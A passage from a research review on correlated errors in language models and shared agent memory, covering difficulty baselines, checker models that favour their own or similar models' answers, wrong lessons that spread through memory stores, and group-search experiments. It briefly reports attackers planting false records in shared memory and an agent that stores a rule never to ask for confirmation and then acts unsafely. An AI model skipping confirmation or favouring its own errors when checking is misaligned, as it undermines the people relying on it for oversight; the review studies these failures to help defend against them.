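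Before the launch, people's errors already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors across five subject areas. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but five subject areas are too few to establish it.

### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can decide the result.

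Suppose that two models answer 100 questions. On 20 hard ones, each model fails half the time, and on 80 easy ones, each fails 5 percent of the time. On any given question, one model's failure makes the other's no more likely. Each model fails on 14 questions on average. A baseline that uses only these overall error rates predicts

100 × 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 2 joint failures.

The expected number is actually

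20 × 0.5² + 80 × 0.05² = 5.2.

The models fail together more than two and a half times as often as the first baseline predicts. When the baseline accounts for difficulty, they fail together no more often than predicted.

The figure of 5.2 matters most for safety because a second model assigned to catch the first one's mistakes would miss 5.2 of every 14, whatever the baseline. The operator's choice of remedy depends on the explanation. If the questions are hard for every available model, swapping one model for another will not help, but better information, a human reviewer or a conventional program might. If the models share a quirk from their training, a model with a different ancestry could correct it.

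Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with a baseline from educational testing that accounts for each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the baseline predicted. On Hugging Face the excess shrank, but the models still formed groups that broadly matched their developers, families and training methods. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a shared developer mattered more on Hugging Face.

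The choice of models matters too, because an analyst usually has to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model in the sample fails a question because of a shared weakness, the method rates the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method rated many questions as extremely hard or easy, and the models appeared almost independent. When they added other developers' models, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

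This creates a problem for shared lesson stores, which Jo and colleagues do not discuss. An analyst who estimates task difficulty only from agents that have all read the same wrong lesson will conclude that the tasks the lesson covers are hard and that the agents fail independently. To detect the lesson's effect, the analyst needs results from agents that have not read it.

Measuring difficulty independently of the models being compared avoids some of this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which reported the finding behind Ghanem and Al-Bander's β of 0.46, measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single model.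 Equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap between the vote's actual accuracy and that figure.

In Kohli's study, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that adjusting for difficulty, measured by the small models' errors, hardly changed the correlation among leading models on their main test. Neither adjustment fully accounts for difficulty, since a question can be hard for strong language models without being hard for people or small models. But both results make it unlikely that ordinary difficulty explains most of the overlap in errors.

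### When one model checks another

Operators often use a second model to check answers, and they could also use one to check lessons before agents read them. If the checker makes the same error as the model that wrote the lesson, it will approve the error. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when those answers differed from their own. A model that screens lessons could therefore admit lessons that repeat its own errors to the store and reject lessons that would correct them.

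Goel and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 other models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair by how much more the two models' multiple-choice answers agreed than their accuracy would predict. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model scored 41 percent.

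The effect is strongest when a model checks itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so some errors are hard to catch whether or not the checker made them.

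*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how neural networks work, and neither consistently favoured explanations from its own model family.

A reviewer that is a different model can find more errors, but a smaller share of its objections may be correct. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by a different model with reviews by the same one. The best different model found 58 percent of factual errors, against 48 percent for the same model. On code, a GPT reviewer found 40 percent of errors, against 37 percent for the same model. However, only 36 percent of the GPT reviewer's objections were correct, against 47 percent for the same model. Sion and April found the reverse with another pair of models, so the result depends on the pair and the task.

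Hossain and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of the trade-off between catching mistakes and raising false alarms. A leading model would miss about 48 percent of the wrong decisions made by another developer's leading model. A small open-weight model would miss about 43 percent, but would also object to about 29 correct decisions in every 100 it checked, compared with 6 for the leading model. Weakly correlated errors are useful in a checker only if the operator has the capacity to investigate its false alarms.

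A different model may be more valuable as a source of lessons than as a judge of them. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels written by weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This is probably because a model can learn more from one that knows things it does not, which also applies when a model reads lessons instead of training on labels.

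An operator can measure how much the models' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on about 100 examples with trusted answers and recording which errors they share. For a lesson store, the equivalent would be a set of lessons known to be right or wrong, including mistakes the lesson-writing model has made. The operator can then measure what share of those mistakes a proposed checker accepts, which is a better guide to the checker's value than who developed it.

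## Experiments on how mistakes spread through stored lessons

Any checker will miss some wrong lessons, and a wrong lesson that reaches the store can keep causing errors even after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

### How a wrong lesson outlives its deletion

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an example of how such a lesson begins. The rules of a booking task forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries it anyway and the payment fails. The agent wrongly concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and saves a lesson that recommends retrying the forbidden payment with the steps reordered.

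From there the error can last through four steps:

1. An agent with a similar task retrieves the lesson.
2. The agent follows it and tries to pay with a certificate.
3. Software stores the trajectory, which now includes that attempt.
4. A model reads the trajectory to write new lessons, and may again blame some other detail for the failure.

If someone deletes the original lesson after the third step, the trajectory remains, and the fourth step can still produce a new lesson with the same error. This can happen even if the model that writes the new lesson was never given the original.

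Wang and colleagues break the chance of this into three factors. Let q be the probability that the trajectories behind a new lesson include one from an agent that had read a bad lesson. Let α be the probability that the new lesson is then bad as well, and η the probability that the store accepts it. The chance that all three things happen is

q × α × η.

For example, values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 give 12 percent. An operator can reduce any of the three. Excluding every trajectory from agents that read the deleted lesson would bring q to zero for that lesson, but this requires a record of which lessons each agent retrieved. The formula covers a single new lesson and does not imply that errors accumulate over time.

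Mistakes can enter an agent's memory without anyone intending harm. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to go ahead without checking. The agent saves a general rule never to ask for confirmation, and later takes unsafe actions on other tasks. Even when a stored note is accurate, an agent may infer a broader rule when it reads the note, and checking lessons before storage cannot catch this error. Attackers can also plant false records. A study cited in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that these spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories.

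### Agents copy experience that resembles the task

The harm a bad record does depends on how closely agents follow what they retrieve. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, mostly running the older model GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. Each agent stored past tasks with its outputs and retrieved one to four similar examples for each new task. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property.

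Copying helps when the stored output is right. The table gives success rates, in percent, under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

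Storing every task gave worse results than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. In the last row, known answers stood in for a careful human reviewer, which few operators can afford for every task. Using a language model as the judge achieved much of the same gain on hospital records but none on driving.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether copied errors were the cause. They reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples, but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately. Under the two looser rules for adding tasks, the gap between the original and corrected versions then widened as tasks accumulated, as expected if agents copy errors, store the results and copy them again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two versions initially differed only in whether the stored outputs were correct.

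One rule deleted records that had led to poor results over at least five retrievals, and it helped only when those results were judged well. When they were checked against known answers, success rose to 42.7 percent on hospital records, 51.8 percent on driving and 67.7 percent on network attacks. When a language model judged them, success barely changed on hospital records and fell on the other two tasks, including a drop from 60.7 to 53.1 percent on network attacks. The model sometimes deleted useful examples. Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It shrank the stores by 60 to 85 percent and lowered success by at most 1.5 points, but it was meant to save space, not to remove errors.

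Presenting memory differently may not help either. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), agents on long tasks followed stored memory that conflicted with their current task. The memory did about as much damage whether it appeared among the agent's standing instructions or below the page the agent was reading.

### Trajectories compared with lessons

The agents in Xiong and colleagues' experiments stored trajectories, so errors can spread even without stored lessons. Lessons are shorter than trajectories and should apply more widely. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the move from trajectories to abstract lessons as the evolution of agent memory. Recent experiments suggest that the losses from this move often outweigh the gains.

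In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. A model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds of revision, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. When the model instead wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle. The solutions were correct in both cases, so repeated revision caused the drop. In a broader test on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten tries without memory, its average success rate fell from 58.5 to 38.5 percent.

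To find out which part of revision was harmful, the researchers restricted what the lesson-writing model could do or see.

| How the model updated the store | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons, but rewrote none | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the trajectories and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

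Hiding the old lessons from the writer raised success by 20 points, which is direct evidence that faulty lessons can distort the ones written after them. The writer read the old lessons directly, so they could influence new lessons without first changing an agent's actions. An operator can prevent this by having the writer read only trajectories, but old lessons could still influence new ones through agents' actions.

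Revision often strips out the conditions under which a lesson applies. On a simulated shopping site, one stored workflow led agents to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and removing it raised the success rate. IBM's paging guideline caused the opposite error, leading its agent to stop after the first page. When Zhang and colleagues combined the lessons from 15 science tasks in one store, it accumulated overgeneral lessons about five times as fast as stores built from one task at a time. This result somewhat supports partitioning a store by task, even when only one agent reads it.

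The decline also occurred in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models inspect, revise and delete their own memories over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 ended at 68 percent, below the 78 percent it scored without memory, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended below its starting point. GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, ending at 48 percent, up from 40 percent.

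Lessons sometimes work better than trajectories. On tasks with everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74 percent with the best lesson-based method and 70 percent with the best trajectory-based one. Trajectories also take up far more space, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction as their histories grow.

### Guidance that the agent discards after use

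Wang and colleagues tested a compromise called Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps its trajectories and their outcomes but writes fresh guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It first checks which kind of help worked best on up to ten similar past tasks. The options are raw trajectories, a pattern of successful actions to imitate, a general plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. For the last three, a model writes the guidance from about five retrieved trajectories.

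The researchers compared this with storing trajectories, lessons or both. They used three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, on three benchmarks: simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. It then attempted separate test tasks with the memory frozen. The table shows the percentage success rates after the tenth round for three of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the average of all nine.

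| What the agent kept | Llama, household | Qwen, shopping | Gemma, science | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 29.3 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 41.6 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Lessons | 42.7 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 33.3 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 54.7 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 59.9 |

Stored lessons were better than no memory in all nine combinations, so the title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates the case against them. But they were worse than trajectories in seven of the nine, and adding lessons to trajectories also lowered success in seven. Temporary guidance had the best average. It needed about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone, so writing new guidance each time did not increase the number of calls.

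Anti-Persistence also chooses among kinds of guidance, which could explain part of its lead. A more controlled comparison varied only whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks. Discarding was better in all four combinations of model and task. The difference was largest for Llama on household tasks, at 54.7 percent with discarding and 26.7 percent with storing, and smallest for Qwen on the same tasks, at 96.0 percent and 92.7 percent.

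The effect of lessons also varied greatly between models. ExpeL, an established method that extracts general rules from past tasks, cut Llama's success rate on the household tasks from 29 percent to 7 percent but raised Qwen's from 70 percent to 88 percent. The experiment does not show whether Llama wrote worse lessons or used them less well, which an operator running both models would need to know. If Llama wrote bad lessons, a shared store could pass them to Qwen, but if it used lessons badly, the same store might help Qwen but harm Llama.

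Another test separated the effect of a lesson's content from that of the model that wrote it. GPT-5.5 prepared pairs of skills, one correct and one wrong, and Qwen attempted 30 app-based tasks with each set. It succeeded on 23 percent without skills, 40 percent with the correct ones and 20 percent with the wrong ones. Qwen completed about six fewer tasks with the wrong skills than with the correct ones, but only about one fewer than with no skills, which is too small a difference to show harm.

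Screening lessons had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before storage, Qwen's success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent when the researchers permanently added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence. Lessons that pass a check may still help less than guidance written for the current task. AutoRefine, a method that regularly deletes the lessons with the worst record, did better than plain lesson storage in two of the nine combinations and worse in six. It also writes and retrieves lessons differently, so deletion may not explain these results.

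### How far experiments support error reproduction

Stored lessons can lower success without passing errors on to new lessons. To look for signs that errors do spread this way, Wang and colleagues traced which earlier lessons agents had in view when they produced the trajectories behind each new lesson. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other lessons. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on household tasks.

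This is only an association. If one kind of task is especially hard, a lesson about it and that lesson's descendants will seem harmful even if all of them are correct, because agents retrieve them mainly when they face that task. A flag also doesn't show whether the later lesson contains the same error as the earlier one. Wang and colleagues do not report how many lessons were in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

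Separate experiments support parts of the cycle. Xiong and colleagues showed that agents copy errors from stored trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues showed that old lessons can spoil new ones. Neither group deleted a wrong lesson and checked whether it came back. This would be simple to test by planting a wrong lesson, letting agents work with it, deleting it, and comparing how often it reappears with how often it appears in runs where it was never planted.

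Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, came closer to running the full loop, though with facts instead of lessons. An agent answered questions from a store and wrote its answers back into it, and nothing ever left the store. If the store has n records, a share f of them false, and the next record is false with probability g, the expected change in the false share is

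(g − f) / (n + 1).

The store gets worse whenever the agent's new records are false more often than the existing ones. If 30 percent of the stored records are false, an agent that is wrong 40 percent of the time raises that share, and one that is wrong 20 percent of the time gradually lowers it.

By the end of an experimental run, false records had usually either taken over the store or been diluted by true ones. When every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. A consistency check on new records made the problem worse because it favoured the false majority, leaving stores more than 99 percent false. Adding verified records early helped more than adding the same number later.

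These results depend on the set-up. Chen and colleagues planted the first false records, and the agent retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity instead, as most working stores do, caused a 50-percentage-point change in the share of runs that false records took over. If real stores also tend towards one extreme or the other, a store's partitions could end up in different states.

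### From one agent's memory to a fleet

Most of these experiments follow a single agent that reads its own past work. They show that the agent's success rate can fall, but they don't test whether agents that share a store fail on the same tasks, which fleet operators also need to know. A few studies come closer to testing this.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a habit passes from one agent to another. The first agent's evaluator favoured long answers, and the second agent read the first one's store. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's answers also became longer. This did not happen with a newer DeepSeek model, or with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. A preference for citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. Having a model summarise the stored answers reduced the effect on length by 84 percent, so the rewriting that damaged Zhang and colleagues'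 lessons can also weaken a bad habit. The comparison of models used only six test tasks, but the study suggests that not every flaw in a store spreads.

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents contributed claims about fictional events to one store, and a separate reader answered questions using only that store. When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of cases across four models. When the store also held a competing true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 15 percent of cases. Because the reader could not consult other sources, the 97 to 99 percent figure is an upper limit for agents that can.

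Li and colleagues also tested the effect of letting agents read one another's claims. With Claude Opus 5, turning off this access cut the number of claims per scenario from 8.3 to 2.2, but about 0.5 were false in both cases. Sharing mostly made agents repeat what was already in the store, which would inflate a support count like IBM's. Admitting only claims from sources labelled authoritative reduced the reader's false answers to 6 to 9 percent, compared with 32 to 47 percent when the store accepted everything. This filter failed when a false claim carried the authoritative label.

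In one condition of this experiment, agents keep their claims private, which leaves the store empty. The reader then gives no false answers because it declines to answer at all, so this condition does not show how agents with separate stores would perform.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured joint failures directly, but varied the agents' models instead of their stores. Failures were least strongly linked when two agents from different vendors worked in parallel, but even then the odds that one agent failed were about 18.5 times as high when the other had failed. If each agent failed on 38 percent of tasks, both would fail on about 29 percent, compared with 14 percent if their failures were independent. The link was strongest when both agents used the same model and one passed its work to the other, although the second agent may simply have inherited the first one's errors.

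*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents that had a shared store with agents that had private ones, but it measured success at joint tasks rather than the spread of mistakes. Agents that did not know about one another completed joint tasks through the shared store and never completed one with private stores. In a simulation of reviewers that share a faulty source, He and Yu programmed the spread of the fault in advance. They also prepared 120 tasks that others could use to test real models. Margalit and colleagues tested a functioning memory service for fleets of agents, but looked for leaks, contradictions and missing records of where entries came from.

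No published experiment appears to have compared how often agents fail on the same tasks when they share a store and when they have separate ones. Researchers could easily do this by building several stores, giving pairs of agents the same tasks, and counting joint failures with and without a shared store. Repeating the test with different models would show whether changing the model or dividing the store reduces joint failures more. Wang and colleagues may already have the separate-store half of the data, since they ran each design three times on the same test tasks, and each run presumably built its own store. If agents with separate stores failed on nearly the same tasks as agents with a common one, the cause would lie in the models or the tasks, and dividing the store would do little to prevent joint failures.

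## Simulations and experiments on how connected groups search

Sharing can harm a fleet even when every lesson in the store is true. Agents that all learn one workable method may stop looking for a better one, leaving the fleet with mediocre results. They also share that method's weaknesses, so they are more likely to fail together. Researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed, using simulated agents or groups of people who worked on the same task and could see some of one another's answers.

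### How a good answer can hide a better one

Copying does the most harm when small changes to a solution often make it worse. Suppose a solution consists of three yes-or-no choices, written as 0s and 1s. The solution 111 scores 10, 000 scores 6, 011 scores 5, and all the others score less than 5. An agent at 011 is one change away from the best solution. An agent at 000 scores higher than one at 011 but is stuck, because any single change lowers its score. Researchers call such a problem rugged because a map of its scores has several peaks, in this case at 111 and 000.

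In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2005; final version 2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of agents working on rugged problems. In each round, an agent copies the entire solution of the best agent it is linked to if that solution scores higher than its own. Otherwise, it changes one of its own choices at random and keeps the change only if its score rises.

An agent at 011 that sees a neighbour at 000 will therefore copy it and get stuck at 6. If the two are further apart in the network, the agent has time to search before 000 reaches it. In each round, it has a 1 in 3 chance of making the one change that leads to 111, the best solution. Its chance of finding 111 first is 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 percent, over three rounds and 87 percent over five. Once it has found 111, the other agents benefit from copying it.

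Lazer and Friedman found this pattern in larger problems. Well-connected groups did better at first because good solutions reached everyone quickly, but poorly connected groups searched more thoroughly and ended with better solutions. On a problem with a single peak, nobody can get stuck on an inferior solution, so rapid copying just gets everyone to the best one sooner.

*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups of 16 agents. The best solution found by agents that only copied was worse than the best found by agents that worked alone, because copying reduced the number of solutions the group explored. But the copiers scored higher on average, because weak members could adopt a strong member's solution. An engineering team that needs one good design and a fleet that needs every agent to do well may therefore want different amounts of sharing.

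### Sharing evidence instead of answers

A group can also give up too early without copying anyone's solution. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who learn from one another's experimental results. In a simple version of the model, they choose between a treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, although nobody knows this yet. Each scientist uses the treatment that currently seems better, then updates this opinion using results from their own and their colleagues' patients.

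If everyone sees the same early run of unlucky results, they may all abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a poorly connected community, some scientists have not seen those results and keep testing. Zollman found that communities could be more reliable when their members knew less about colleagues' results, but that they took longer to reach agreement.

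Zollman's model resembles a lesson store more closely than Lazer and Friedman's does, because a lesson often summarises evidence. One can infer from Zollman's model that if a few agents have bad luck with a tool and save a lesson to avoid it, the others may never have the successes that would show the lesson is wrong.

The benefit of limiting communication depends on how likely the early evidence is to be misleading. Suppose the known treatment works for 50 percent of patients and the new one for 55 percent. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has a 26 percent chance of helping fewer than five. In a trial of 1,000, its chance of helping fewer than 500 is below 0.1 percent, so colleagues are unlikely to share a misleading result.

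*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that less communication helped mainly when learning was hard, with few scientists, small samples and treatments of nearly equal quality. In easier conditions, withholding results slowed the community without making it noticeably more reliable. The model therefore offers a reason to be careful about sharing lessons drawn from a few ambiguous trajectories, but little reason to hold back lessons supported by strong evidence.

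Zollman's later work, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, adds that differences of opinion should last long enough to prevent a hasty decision but not so long that they prevent agreement. Either limiting information or starting with scientists who hold strong opposing beliefs achieves this, but doing both works worse than either alone because the community stays divided. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that sparse networks, errors in communication and reluctance to change one's mind can all help in the same way, by preserving different solutions for a while.

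### Experiments with people

People do not follow a simulation's copying rule exactly, so the predictions needed testing on people. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Group members tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, reports that densely connected groups did best on easy problems and sparser ones did better as the problems became more rugged.

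#### Shorter paths helped

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got a different result in 2012. Groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the point with the highest score. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a point at the same time, after seeing all the earlier choices and scores of three neighbours. Everyone had three neighbours in all eight networks tested, but the average number of links between two members (the average path length) ranged from 2.20 to 3.87.

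Groups in networks with shorter paths scored higher, even on rugged maps. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) reanalyzed 232 of the games and estimated that one extra link of average path length lowered a group's average score by 4.65 points. The p-value, the probability of a relationship at least this strong if path length made no difference, was 0.010 when they counted each game separately. It rose to 0.082 when they averaged the games for each network, because there were only eight networks. The human result is therefore suggestive, but less certain than the number of games implies.

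#### Longer paths helped

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the reverse among 180 people trained in statistics. Participants chose which variables to include in a model that predicted, for instance, a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables to choose from, there were 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible models.

Each of the eight trials compared two groups with the same data and the same starting models. In one group, each member could see the four best models from the rest of the group. In the other, members sat in a ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours. Good models spread much faster in the first group, which was fully connected. In each of 15 rounds, participants either copied a visible model or changed their own by adding or removing one variable. If the change made the model worse, the software restored the previous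 version.

After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 percent better than in the rings, because 64 percent of the members had immediately copied the best model available. By the end, the rings had both a better top model and a better average in all eight trials. If the two networks were equally good, one type would do better in all eight trials only once in 128 experiments. The rings' top models were on average 20 percent better. Four of the eight rings found the best possible model, and none of the fully connected groups did.

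Participants chose to explore equally often in the ring and fully connected networks. But in the fully connected groups, many of them started each exploration from the same copied model, so they tried many of the same changes. The ring groups tested 36 percent more distinct models. A fleet operator who counted only how often agents tried something new could miss this loss of variety.

#### Occasional contact

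Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people could see one another's work rather than who could see whose. People in groups of three each had 17 attempts to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. They saw the other two members' latest routes before every attempt after the first in one condition, before every third attempt in another, and never in the last.

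The researchers then ran a second set of trials in which people could reload their own best route so far with one click.

| Contact with the other two members | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Distinct routes tried per trial | Shortest route found when people could reload their own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
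| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the map and people's ability. Their routes were, on average, as good as those of groups in constant contact. Compared with people who worked alone, they found better routes on average but did not find the shortest route significantly more often.

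Bernstein and colleagues also looked at attempts that were nearly right, with 22 or 23 of the 25 legs correct. People in constant contact had such a route in 18.5 percent of rounds but improved on it only 2.9 percent of the time. People in occasional contact had one in only 10.6 percent of rounds but improved on it 8.9 percent of the time. Even the person with the best route in a group gained from seeing the others' routes after a period apart, because a worse route could contain a correct leg that the best one lacked.

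Letting people reload their own best route had much the same effect as constant contact. Average routes improved, but people clearly explored less, trying 20 to 29 percent fewer distinct routes. Occasional contact also lost its advantage, though the fall from 48.3 to 39.3 percent could be due to chance. A person's own stored answers can therefore narrow the search even when nobody else can read them.

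### Why the experiments disagree

The way people copy may explain much of the conflict. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds under two copying rules. Each agent looked at a few others and considered either their highest-scoring solution or their most common one, depending on the rule. The agent adopted that solution only if it scored higher than the agent's own. Otherwise, the agent tried changing one part of its own solution.

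Poorly connected networks did better when agents considered the highest-scoring solution, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while well-connected networks did better when agents considered the most common solution, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. The most common solution is often no better than the agent's own, so the agent goes back to exploring. The group therefore converges slowly enough to find good solutions, which a well-connected network then helps to spread. On rugged problems, agents that considered the most common of three solutions did better in every network than those that considered the best of three.

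Barkoczi and Galesic point out that Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a choice that two or three of their neighbours had made. Brackbill and Centola's participants saw a ranking and often copied the leader. This difference in copying is consistent with the results of both experiments, but nobody assigned the copying rules at random, so other differences between the experiments could matter too.

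One such difference is what people could do after copying. Mason and Watts's participants could pick any point on the map, and they often copied only roughly, choosing a point near a neighbour's, so copying itself produced new information. Brackbill and Centola's participants copied a model exactly and could then change only one variable at a time, so leaving a local peak was nearly impossible. However, Brackbill and Centola got the same ranking of networks in simulations where people sometimes moved to a worse model at random.

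The two experiments also compared different kinds of network. In seven of Brackbill and Centola's eight trials, the slower network was a ring of ten people, each linked to the nearest four. Its average path length works out at 1.67, compared with 2.20 for the fastest of Mason and Watts's networks. Both results could therefore hold if groups do best with an intermediate amount of connection, and Mason and Watts tested networks on the sparse side of it while Brackbill and Centola tested networks on the dense side. The groups also differed in size and task, so this is only a possibility.

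Which network works best also depends on what agents share. Akçakır and colleagues let simulated agents collaborate as well as copy. A collaborating agent keeps its own solution and asks its neighbours, who have different skills, how to improve it. Sparse networks gave better results when agents mostly copied, and fully connected networks did when agents mostly collaborated. Groups that collaborated first and copied later did well on both their best solution and their average one, because they copied only after the search had slowed.

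### Sixteen language-model agents

In July 2026, He and colleagues tested language-model agents on Mason and Watts's task. Each group had 16 copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, arranged in one of the same eight networks. Because the original maps were not public, the researchers made 60 new ones at three levels of difficulty, with scores from 0 to 100. Groups played every map in every network, for a total of 480 games. In each round, every agent received its own past choices and scores and those of its three neighbours. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that they belonged to a network, but not where to begin.

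Of the agents' 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the exact centre of the map. In a second version of the experiment, He and colleagues changed only the first prompt, adding a sentence that told the agent to choose its first point uniformly at random.

That sentence raised the average score over the whole game by 9.44 points. Differences in path length across the eight networks accounted for less than 3 points at most. With random starts, each extra link of average path length lowered the score by 1.37 points. With the default start, the estimated drop was 0.41 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the last round, path length made no difference in either version, but groups with random starts were still 6.53 points ahead.

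The shared start is a common-mode effect, although He and colleagues do not use the term. A single cause, the model's usual response to this prompt, made 16 agents act identically before any had seen another's choice. The centre is a reasonable first guess for one agent working alone, but 16 identical guesses give the group no more information than one.

The size of the loss is easy to estimate. On the hardest maps, about 5 percent of points scored 80 or more. If 16 agents choose at random, the chance that at least one finds such a point in the first round is

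1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56.

If all 16 agents choose the centre, and the centre is no better than any other point, the chance is 0.05. The agents must then move apart for several rounds before they can learn anything new from their neighbours. This also explains why network structure made little difference with the default start.

He and colleagues suggest that the model did not account for where the other agents would start, but they cannot rule out a simple preference for midpoints. Either way, separate memories would not have prevented the problem, because the agents had no memories to share in the first round.

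Once the games began, the agents copied their neighbours a great deal. He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. For comparison, they ran two conventional search programs that built a statistical estimate of the map from the same information.

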